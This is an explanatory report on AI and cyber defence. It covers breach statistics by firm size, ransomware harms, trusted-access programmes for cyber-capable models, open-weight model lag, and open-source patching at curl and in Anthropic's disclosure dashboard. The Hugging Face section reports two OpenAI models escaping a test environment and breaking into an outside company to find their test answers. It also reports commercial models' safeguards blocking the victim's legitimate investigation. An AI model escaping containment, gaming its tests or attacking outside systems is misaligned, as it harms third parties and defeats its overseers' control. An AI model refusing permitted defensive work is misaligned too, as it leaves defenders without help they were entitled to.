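The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* asks a random sample of businesses about breaches and attacks, whether or not they told the police or hired anyone to help, so it comes closer than Verizon's case files to measuring a firm's chance of being attacked. In the 2025 edition, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, including 67% of medium-sized businesses (50 to 249 employees) and 74% of large ones.

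Firms can report only the attacks they notice, so these figures may not contradict the claim that criminals favour small firms. Suppose the true rate was 74% for every business. The survey would still show 43% if the average business noticed an attack 58% of the time. A large company with a security team and monitoring software could easily notice far more attacks than a shop whose owner looks after the computers.

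The survey also counts failed attempts. Phishing was by far the most common incident, and a company with 5,000 email accounts is almost certain to receive a fraudulent message in a year, while a firm with three might not. The high rate reported by large companies would therefore result partly from having more staff.

Ransomware figures should be less affected by this problem, because attackers announce the attack in order to be paid. The survey estimated that about 1% of businesses, or 19,000, were victims of ransomware crime, up from less than 0.5% the year before. But a company that catches intruders before they encrypt anything may never learn that they planned to demand a ransom.

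Large organisations are also better at stopping an attack once it has begun. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries by Sophos, which sells security products. Among organisations with 100 to 250 employees, 34% had stopped an attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. The survey included no organisation with fewer than 100 employees, so the smallest firms could be doing worse still. A large firm may face more attacks than a small one and still suffer serious damage from a smaller share of them.

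### Who is missing from the records

Many counts of ransomware victims come from leak sites, where ransomware groups name organisations and threaten to publish their data. A victim who pays quickly may never appear there. Groups also invent victims and repost old break-ins to look more successful. Verizon compared the victims groups had named with payments into the groups' digital wallets, and found that about 9% of the typical group's named victims had paid, compared with 31% of victims in Verizon's own case files. Fabricated entries and missing quick payers could both help explain the difference.

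Leak sites can also make attacks seem to be increasing when they aren't. Suppose a group attacks 1,000 organisations every year and names everyone who refuses to pay. According to Coveware by Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review*, 36% of Coveware's clients paid in the second quarter of 2024, and 20% did by the end of 2025. With those payment rates, the number of victims the group names each year would rise from 640 to 800, an increase of 25%.

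Official records have the opposite weakness, since they depend on victims reporting attacks. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2024 recorded 3,156 ransomware complaints, with losses of about $12 million. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated ransom payments worldwide at $892 million for the same year, a figure repeated in SC Media's *Ransomware incidence spike met with plummeting payment rates* (2026). The FBI counts mainly American victims and leaves out costs such as lost business, but its complaints must still miss most of the money.

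Ransomware records probably miss small victims most often. A listed company may have to tell its investors about an attack, and journalists will notice if a national retailer's shelves are empty. A dentist who pays $10,000 to recover patient files may tell nobody. Australia has required organisations to report ransom payments since May 2025, but only if their annual turnover is at least A$3 million or they run certain critical infrastructure, so the dentist could be exempt.

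Even among recorded breaches, researchers often do not know the victim's size. Verizon knew it for only 7,619 of its breaches, about a third, and 7,153 of those, or 94%, were at organisations with up to 1,000 employees. The share across all its breaches could be anywhere from 32%, if every unclassified victim was large, to 98%, if every one was small, though neither extreme is likely.

Coveware's clients are yet another group of victims. About 59% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 involved organisations with 1,000 employees or fewer, and only 5% involved those with ten or fewer. Very small firms may be unable to afford a professional negotiator, or may decide their data is not worth the fee.

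### Sectors and countries

Among Coveware's clients in that quarter, software companies accounted for 17% of cases, healthcare for 14% and professional services, such as law firms, for 13%. In Verizon's much larger collection, manufacturing had the most breaches, with 2,713, followed by professional services with 2,558 and public administration with 2,410. Healthcare had 1,438 and education 1,252.

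These totals include accidents as well as attacks, which matters most for governments. Insiders caused or contributed to 44% of breaches in public administration, often by sending a letter or email to the wrong person. Insurance claims are more informative about ransomware. In the *Breach Impact Study*, ransomware accounted for 64% of claims by public bodies and 79% of their costs, compared with 39% of claims by small businesses. Public bodies also seem to find it harder to refuse to pay a ransom. In Sophos' survey, 72% of state and local governments paid, more than in any other sector.

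The geographical figures are an even weaker guide to risk. Verizon counts 8,426 breaches from North America, 6,060 from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 2,855 from Asia and the Pacific, and 718 from Latin America and the Caribbean. Latin America has about 8% of the world's people but 4% of these breaches. Criminals could be attacking it less, but the gap could also arise because Verizon has fewer contributors in some regions than in others and disclosure laws vary. Verizon's definition of its Europe, Middle East and Africa region lists North Africa but does not mention the countries south of the Sahara.

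Some signs suggest that criminals are looking for less protected markets. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that leak sites named over 760 organisations in Asia and the Pacific, 59% more than the year before. S-RM, an incident response company, attributes the rise partly to newer groups seeking less mature markets, and partly to firms that had moved online faster than they had improved their security. Stricter privacy laws also gave criminals more to threaten victims with. A fall in payments could account for some of the increase, as in the example of the 1,000 attacks, but probably not all of it.

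### What an attack does to a hospital, a school system and a town

The strongest evidence of physical harm comes from *Hacked to Pieces?*, a 2023 working paper by the health economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay. They matched a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 to treatment records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by 17% to 25%, and took up to three weeks to recover.

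The economists looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack started. Ambulances may take the sickest people elsewhere once a hospital's systems fail, so comparing the death rates of all patients before and after an attack would be misleading. Among patients already in hospital, the risk of dying there rose by 35% to 41%, from about three in 100 to about four. The economists estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

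That estimate is uncertain because it rests on a small number of deaths. It also leaves out younger patients with other insurance, people whose ambulance had to travel further, and patients at neighbouring hospitals that took in the extra cases. The records do not show which failure killed a particular patient, though staff who lose access to test results and medication lists can easily make mistakes. The study also does not establish that poorer hospitals suffer more deaths per attack than richer ones. It does mean that a hospital's losses cannot be measured only as a share of its revenue.

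In early 2023, criminals attacked Minneapolis Public Schools, a district with about 36,000 pupils, and demanded $1 million. The district refused, and the attackers published more than 300,000 files. The Associated Press found complete records of sexual assault cases among them. The district had followed the usual advice not to pay, but much of the harm fell on the children named in the files. Because the district employs thousands of people, Verizon would class it as a large organisation, even though a school district has far less to spend on security than a bank with the same number of staff.

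Lake City, Florida, which has about 12,000 residents, chose instead to pay in June 2019, after ransomware had disabled its email and many other systems for two weeks. The ransom was 42 bitcoins, then worth about $460,000, or about $38 per resident. The city paid only $10,000 of this, and its insurer covered the rest. An uninsured town would have had to pay the full amount or rebuild its records.

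### Whether attackers have moved to smaller victims

If cheap AI tools were making small firms worth attacking, their share of victims should rise, and at first sight it has. In Verizon's 2025 edition, small organisations accounted for 79% of breaches where the victim's size was known (2,842 of 3,593). A year later, their share was 94%. The 2025 edition also found ransomware in 88% of breaches at small organisations, compared with 39% at large ones.

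But Verizon does not study the same group of organisations each year. The number of breaches in its data rose by 86% between the two editions, and in 2025 it warned that its choice of contributors might partly explain why it had so many small victims. Small firms' share of victims can also rise without small firms becoming worse off. In the invented country, it would rise from 90% to about 95% if attacks on small firms doubled, but it would rise just as much if those attacks stayed the same and large firms halved the number of successful attacks on themselves.

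Coveware's figures suggest that victims are getting larger. Its median client had 362 employees in the third quarter of 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Ransomware payments hit record low*, and 750 in the second quarter of 2026. Organisations with more than 10,000 employees rose from 14% to 19% of its cases between the first and second quarters of 2026. However, all of Coveware's published percentages for the second quarter match whole numbers out of 99, so it probably had about a hundred cases. The rise of five percentage points would then be about five clients, which could easily be chance. The median ransom payment that Chainalysis tracked also rose, from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,565 in 2025, which SC Media links to attacks on larger organisations.

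The dates are a further problem. Verizon's cases end in October 2025, before the large improvements in AI vulnerability research that its report describes in early 2026. Coveware's cases run to June 2026, and in the last three months exploited vulnerabilities became less common among them, while phishing and other deception were again the most common method. One quarter is too short to rule out an effect, especially on firms too small to become Coveware's clients.

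The records therefore do not yet show a shift towards smaller victims that anyone could attribute to AI. A repeated random survey would be the best way to detect one, because it would track the chance of an attack for firms of each size and include victims who told nobody. The British survey has the right design but covers only about 2,000 businesses. If 1% of them have suffered a ransomware crime, the sample includes only around 20 victims, far too few to compare small firms with large ones or one year with the next.

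## Who gets access to the strongest defensive models

To repair software, an AI model first has to find a flaw, and it often writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, to prove that the flaw is real. These steps are most of the work of an attack, so a criminal can use the same model to exploit the flaw instead of fixing it. AI companies therefore spent much of 2026 deciding which customers could use their strongest models for security work.

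Attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same thing, so training it to refuse dangerous requests isn't enough. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, that became public in December 2025. A defender might want an exploit to check that a patch works, while a criminal might want one to break into unpatched websites. GPT-5.5 writes the exploit for users OpenAI has vetted. It refuses other users and offers them safer help, such as a program that checks which version of React a website runs.

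### A scheme for choosing defenders

In June 2025, before the companies had to make such choices on a large scale, *Asymmetry by Design* proposed a method for making them. Under its general strategy, which it calls differential access, a developer controls who can use a model's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. For a low-risk model, the developer should "promote access", for example by publishing the model or subsidising its use. For a riskier one, it should "manage access" by checking customers' identities and monitoring what they do. If a model could give an ordinary user the hacking abilities of a state, the developer should "deny by default" and admit only a few carefully vetted defenders. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments would have access.

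The developer then judges applicants on whether they can use the model securely and how much others depend on them. In one illustration, a developer with a high-risk model admits security companies, infrastructure operators and software suppliers, and turns away small businesses. A small clinic would do badly on both criteria. Many people depend on a large hospital, but one with a weak security team may not be able to use the model safely. The scheme puts such "low-maturity critical actors" in a separate category.

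Some of the proposals would protect organisations that don't use the model themselves. A government could keep the most dangerous model to itself and use it to run realistic test attacks on other organisations. A developer could also give early access to companies that build security products for power and water utilities.

*Asymmetry by Design* also warns about side effects. Selective access can distort competition, because a security company with the best model can sell a better product than an equally skilled rival without it. Many under-resourced defenders lack the money and expertise to use a powerful model even if they have permission. Shutting out defenders can also backfire, because attackers may steal a model, build their own or download an open one that is only slightly worse.

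### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and its successors

Anthropic began close to the "deny by default" end. In early April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, to selected organisations instead of releasing it publicly. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners: six large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services and the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom), three companies that sell security products (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. All eleven are American, and only the Linux Foundation is a non-profit. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model.

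Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A job in which the model read ten million tokens of code and wrote one million would cost $375. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the first members did not have to pay the full cost themselves. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, which it did not name. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the new group included organisations in healthcare, water and power, sectors that the first group had mostly lacked. Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. A major attack on a hospital software company might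 affect that many people, but one on a single hospital wouldn't. The expanded project had about 200 members, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

In August Anthropic began offering code scans by Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to customers who could not use the model directly. Through a product called Claude Security, the model could scan a customer's code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer could not ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, since a criminal cannot steer a model that returns only patches or alerts. At first only customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could use Claude Security with Mythos 5,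 and it scans only code that the customer owns, so a clinic that buys all its software has nothing to submit. Anthropic expected to reach hospitals and utilities through the security products they already used, and was working with the makers of those products to add Mythos 5.

Anthropic opened direct access in October, when it extended its existing Cyber Verification Program to newer Mythos models. The program's terms divide applicants into three tiers.

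| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
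| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Charities, universities and government teams can apply as organisations, and a volunteer who maintains open-source software can apply as an individual with a passport or national identity card and, if asked, a live selfie. To apply for Defense Access, an organisation must give its business registration number and describe its security work. It must also confirm that staff log in with a second proof of identity and that, at least every seven days, it replaces the keys its programs use to access the model. From 15 December, it will need a login method that resists phishing and will no longer be allowed to use long-lived keys.

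These requirements are reasonable, because anyone who stole an approved customer's login would also get access to the model. But they exclude organisations that cannot manage their own passwords, and those organisations may need the help most. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls, among other things. A small testing firm without a well-known accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work for a client.

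The price has fallen as well. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the lowest rates for the latest version are $8 for every million tokens the model reads and $40 for every million it writes. At those rates, the $375 job would cost $120. Applicants need a paid plan, and those on the cheaper Pro plan must buy separate credits to use a Mythos model.

Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic says its public models are enough to review code, patch known problems and sort through security alerts. A small organisation without special approval is therefore at less of a disadvantage than it was in April, when the public had no model of that strength.

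### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started with more applicants and looser admission criteria. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and announced in April that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI objected to companies trying to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred automated identity checks and other objective evidence of trustworthiness, and said it wanted to serve legitimate defenders "large and small", including those protecting public services.

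Approved users got versions of OpenAI's existing models that refused fewer security requests. The most trusted users could also ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can analyse a program without its source code. That could help an organisation that relies on software it did not write, if someone there can understand the results.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. This first version mainly refused less than ordinary GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much better at hacking. GPT-5.5 declined to try the React exploit on a live machine, even for a vetted user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber used it to break into a test service and retrieve information about it. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models needed stronger account security, while organisations could instead confirm that their login system resisted phishing. OpenAI did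 not give a price when it announced the model.

The full version, released in June, was more capable as well as more permissive. OpenAI reported that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. At the same time, OpenAI began letting approved security companies build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the products they sell. OpenAI later told organisations that wanted its Daybreak cyber tools to contact their security provider or OpenAI's sales team. A clinic could therefore benefit without applying if it already has a security provider that has joined.

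In August OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defence, while Daybreak Red covers riskier work such as testing exploits and includes a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*). Many defenders had complained that leading models refused legitimate requests, according to *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026). The same month, OpenAI delayed a stronger model, Astra, because it had reached a critical level of hacking ability in safety tests. OpenAI has since added another specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber.

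OpenAI's published totals do not show how many of its approved users work for charities, hospitals or governments in poorer countries. A small organisation can pass an identity check more easily than a test of whether 100 million people depend on it, but it still has to know the programme exists and employ somebody who would use it.

### Governments left outside

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published on 3 June, lists the governments and public bodies that had gained access by then. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks. It had also offered the European Union access after talks, and OpenAI had granted the European Commission access to its cyber model.

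Most other governments and central banks had no comparable access, and Chatham House warned that they could come to depend on American companies for their security. Lack of access matters more to governments than to a clinic, because governments often run software written specially for them. Microsoft can fix Windows for every tax office, but it has no reason to examine the program that one country uses to pay pensions. A central bank that cannot use the strongest models also has trouble judging how much danger they pose to its payment system.

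Chatham House describes two options for countries other than the United States and China. A country could align with one of those two, perhaps offering a company public data, cheap energy or other favours in exchange for access, but no such bargain guarantees that the company will share its newest model during a crisis. Countries could instead coordinate by sharing information about threats, sending experts across borders after an attack and bargaining with AI companies as a group. They could build on an existing network that includes the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Chatham House prefers coordination. A group of countries would have more to offer than any one of them, though it still couldn't force an American company to share a model.

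Later that month, Anthropic switched off two models, including Mythos 5, after the US government restricted their use by foreigners. When the government allowed Mythos 5 back, Anthropic restored it first to a set of American organisations. A foreign central bank that depends on the model could therefore pass all of Anthropic's tests and still lose access because of a decision in which it had no part. The US government also helps review every application for Specialized Access, the tier for testing systems such as interbank transfers.

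By late August the companies were calling for wider access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. In their letter, published as OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories ask governments to speed up trusted-access programmes and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments capable AI and practical help through security companies. They also say AI developers should provide access, training and "significant funding" to critical services that cannot pay. These requests show that the companies running the programmes did not think access alone would be enough. However, the letter commits nobody to a sum or a deadline, and many of its signatories sell the services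 it recommends.

### Why a few large members might protect everyone

The best argument for Project Glasswing's narrow membership is that one patch from Apple or Microsoft can protect every customer, including clinics that never use the Mythos model. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. If 10,000 clinics had received the model instead, they would have found far fewer, because they don't have the source code or the engineers.

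Releasing the model to everyone at once would also have helped criminals before most defenders could react. A large bank might have scanned its programs within days, but the clinic would have had to wait for its suppliers to find the flaws, fix them and send out updates. Chatham House notes that Google had already reported a criminal group using AI to find a software flaw.

The value of the head start depends on how quickly suppliers can use it. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a program, and attackers get an equally good model six months later. If the program's maker can confirm and patch 150 flaws a month, 100 will remain by then. If it can patch only 50 a month, 700 will remain. Anthropic said in June that confirming, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, so the slower case may often be more realistic.

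The policy also does little for rarely used programs, because it favours software with a huge number of users. Carlini and colleagues expected cheap AI to make these rarely used programs worth attacking. A small company that makes a clinic's appointment system, for example, had little chance of joining Glasswing in April and could not apply for Defense Access until October, six months later.

### When safeguards block the victim

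Being outside a programme can also stop an organisation from investigating an attack on itself. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Over a weekend the intruder collected passwords and moved through several groups of the company's machines. Hugging Face's monitoring, which also used AI, raised the alarm.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts how staff examined more than 17,000 recorded actions from an attack. They first sent the records to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. They ran it on their own machines, so the stolen passwords in the records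 stayed inside the company.

The intruder turned out to be two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to their tests (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). OpenAI had not yet released one of them to the public, but this did not stop the model from attacking an outside company. Meanwhile, the safeguards on public models hampered the victim.

Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare a capable model of their own before an attack, and did not conclude that companies should remove those safeguards. Its advice is realistic for a company that works with AI every day, but a clinic would probably have to rely on someone else. Getting approval in advance could solve part of the problem, since Anthropic's Defense Access now covers investigations of this kind. But Hugging Face's intruder needed only a weekend, and an organisation that applies after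 a break-in may wait two days for an answer.

### How long a head start lasts

A developer can delay the spread of a capability only until somebody publishes an open-weight model that has it. On 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber security. It based the estimate on GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face used.

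If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between early October and early November 2026. The launch partners would have had six or seven months to prepare, and an organisation that joined on 2 June would have had four or five. A small software company that got Defense Access when it opened to Mythos models on 6 October would have had a month at most. The lag begins again with each newer model, so an organisation that joins late can still prepare before attackers get an equivalent of the next one, but it has missed the chance to fix its old flaws before attackers could look for them.

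How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. On short tests of particular skills, it matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. It warned that it could not predict from the new result whether open models would soon repeat the large improvements of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

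GLM-5.3 closed part of that gap sooner than an average lag would suggest. About two months after Mythos 5 appeared, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. It was much worse at turning flaws into attacks, completing 130 attack-building tasks in a six-hour test compared with 247 for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A supplier shut out of Glasswing could therefore have used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws about as well as a member could, but criminals would have been less able to exploit flaws with it than with Mythos 5.

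Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while it tested and improved the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it to remove refusals, and the developer cannot ban criminals from using it or take it back. In a test reported by The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks. Access to Mythos still matters during the months when closed models are ahead, because suppliers can fix many flaws in that time, although Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models have made the dispute over who gets it largely irrelevant.

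The end of the head start helps defenders who have skilled staff but no invitation. A government that runs GLM-5.3 on its own computers doesn't need approval from Anthropic or the US government. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US restricted Anthropic's models. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

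When a model's parameters become public, attackers can get it at the same price as defenders, without a registration number or background check. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A clinic with nobody to run the model gains no new protection from the release, but it now faces criminals who can use the model. The clinic's safety then depends on how many flaws its suppliers have already fixed and whether those fixes have reached its machines.

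## Securing the open-source software that everyone shares

Most of a clinic's suppliers build on open-source software, which its developers publish for anyone to use and change free of charge. One example is curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that it has about 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, medical devices and other products. If AI helps someone find a flaw in curl and the project repairs it, the bank and the clinic both get the repair free, as long as the new version reaches their machines.

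The repair depends on a maintainer, a person who reviews, fixes and releases an open-source project. The software security company Tidelift polled over 400 maintainers in 2024. Six in ten described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, and more than a third had considered quitting, according to IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development*.

Geiger, Howard and Irani (2021), in *The Labor of Maintaining and Scaling Free and Open-Source Software Projects*, interviewed 37 maintainers about how their work changes as a project grows. Answering a user's question can be a pleasant way to attract a new contributor when a project is small, but with millions of users the questions become overwhelming unless somebody sets up rules and roles for handling them. Projects often put off that organising, and Geiger and colleagues call the work that piles up "scalar debt". They did not choose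 their interviewees at random, so the study explains the pressure but does not show how common it is. They also cite OpenSSL, an encryption library that two-thirds of websites relied on. Its maintainers had struggled for years to find time and money for it before the Heartbleed bug exposed those sites to attack.

### From a flaw to a new version

Repairing a flaw takes six steps: finding it, reporting it, confirming it, writing a patch, testing the patch and releasing a new version. AI has made the first step much easier. In less than a year, three AI tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, a project that people had already checked for decades. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) writes that anyone with time and a willingness to experiment can now find security problems.

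Sending a report also takes little effort, because a model can write it in minutes. But Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, so maintainers spend longer reading them.

AI can usually help confirm a flaw by supplying a short program that triggers it, which researchers used to find difficult to write. A maintainer then has to judge whether the flaw could harm anyone. For example, curl might misbehave only when a programmer combines options that nobody would combine in practice. In Stenberg's experience, models are bad at telling such bugs from vulnerabilities, though he says the same of human reporters.

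Models often suggest a patch as well. Some of the patches sent to curl were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. Well-run projects, at least, had largely automated their testing before AI arrived. Every change to curl goes through about 200 automated checks, and AI reviewers now catch further mistakes. A volunteer whose project has few tests will find it harder to tell whether a patch breaks something else.

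Someone whom users trust still has to publish the new version. At curl, maintainers also work out which versions have the flaw and write a public warning. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that before fixing a serious flaw in October 2026, the project promised advance notice to the makers of Linux distributions and to its paying support customers. Paying customers can thus get a head start even with free software, although the distributions pass the fix on to all their users.

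### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's contest tested how many of these steps a machine could do without human help. In the final, seven teams entered AI systems that worked alone on 54 million lines of code from real C and Java projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems scored points for proving that a flaw existed, patching it quickly and assessing bug reports. They found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, systems had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and produced 11 patches for flaws of this kind.

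The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. That isn't the price of a complete repair, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts proving a flaw, patching it and assessing a bug report as separate successes. The seven teams together spent about $359,000 on computing, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. Since the teams all worked on the same code, a single system would probably cost less per repair.

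The contest also left out the steps that depend most on people. The organisers knew in advance that the planted flaws were real, and no maintainer had to confirm them or release a new version.

DARPA arranged for all seven teams to publish their systems as open-source software, and set aside another $1.4 million for teams that used them to repair important real programs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and SQLite. They earned $830,000 of the prize money, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability. They had to adapt their systems to write reports for people, because the contest versions had produced data for a scoring program.

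Organisations that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, which came third in the contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some did not understand how the system would work on their equipment, while others thought their own staff were enough or could not get permission to use it. The most successful partnership so far is between Trail of Bits, the runner-up, and the US health department, which are looking for flaws in medical devices. Trail of Bits says they have fixed many.

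Cost may not be the main obstacle, because even a free tool needs someone with the authority to run it on a water utility's software. Trail of Bits argues that the contest tools are far cheaper to run than Anthropic's models, on which a company might spend $50,000 or more without realising it. Trail of Bits has an interest in this comparison because it built one of the contest tools. A utility does benefit from the flaws that the contest teams have fixed in Linux if its equipment runs Linux and receives the updates.

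### How many reported flaws get fixed

In 2026 Anthropic used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source code on a much larger scale. Its public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 1,862 findings to maintainers after such a review and another 3,225 without one, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

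*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals from the same page as recorded in May, so readers can see how they have changed.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Vulnerabilities patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
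| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, while the number still unpatched tripled. Over those months, Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week, and projects patched about 23 flaws a week. Both rates are approximate because Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals in November (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

Some of the delay is normal, because maintainers usually get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. Many of the newer reports were therefore not yet overdue. Some projects also fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those patches. But by May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic had also confirmed more flaws than it could report.

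Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as open-source projects had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic says this is largely because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The two totals may also count different kinds of flaw. Still, if paid staff use AI to clear their own backlog while volunteers fall behind, companies with a lot of private code will gain more than organisations that rely on free software.

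Those organisations have benefited somewhat from Anthropic's search. The published findings include flaws in LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, and in the free antivirus program ClamAV. They also include a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, the system that health ministries in many poorer countries use to collect health statistics. Anthropic examined DHIS2 without any ministry having to apply for access to Mythos.

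### curl and the flood of reports

From April 2019 until the end of January 2026, people who reported a real vulnerability in curl could earn a reward. The scheme paid over $100,000 and uncovered 87 vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of reports identified real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. People were submitting convincing reports of flaws that an AI model had made up.

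Each report took three or four members of curl's security team half an hour or more. With three people spending half an hour each, the team needed about 10 hours to find one real vulnerability when 15% of reports were right, and 30 hours when 5% were. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

LWN reports that Stenberg first tried requiring people to say whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming only partly worked. Ending the rewards was meant to remove the incentive to report invented flaws.

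The reports then improved quickly. By April the share that were correct was back to about 15% to 16%, although curl was receiving twice as many reports, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), credited better AI tools, though the end of the rewards may have helped. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Linux and Firefox, reported the same trend in an informal poll Stenberg ran, which suggests that ending curl's rewards was not the main cause. In the autumn Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared.

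Good reports took even more work. The team can close a false report once it has disproved it, but a true one still needs a patch and a public warning. By late May curl was getting more than one good report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week on curl and was now working more. In *The pressure* (2026), he writes that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

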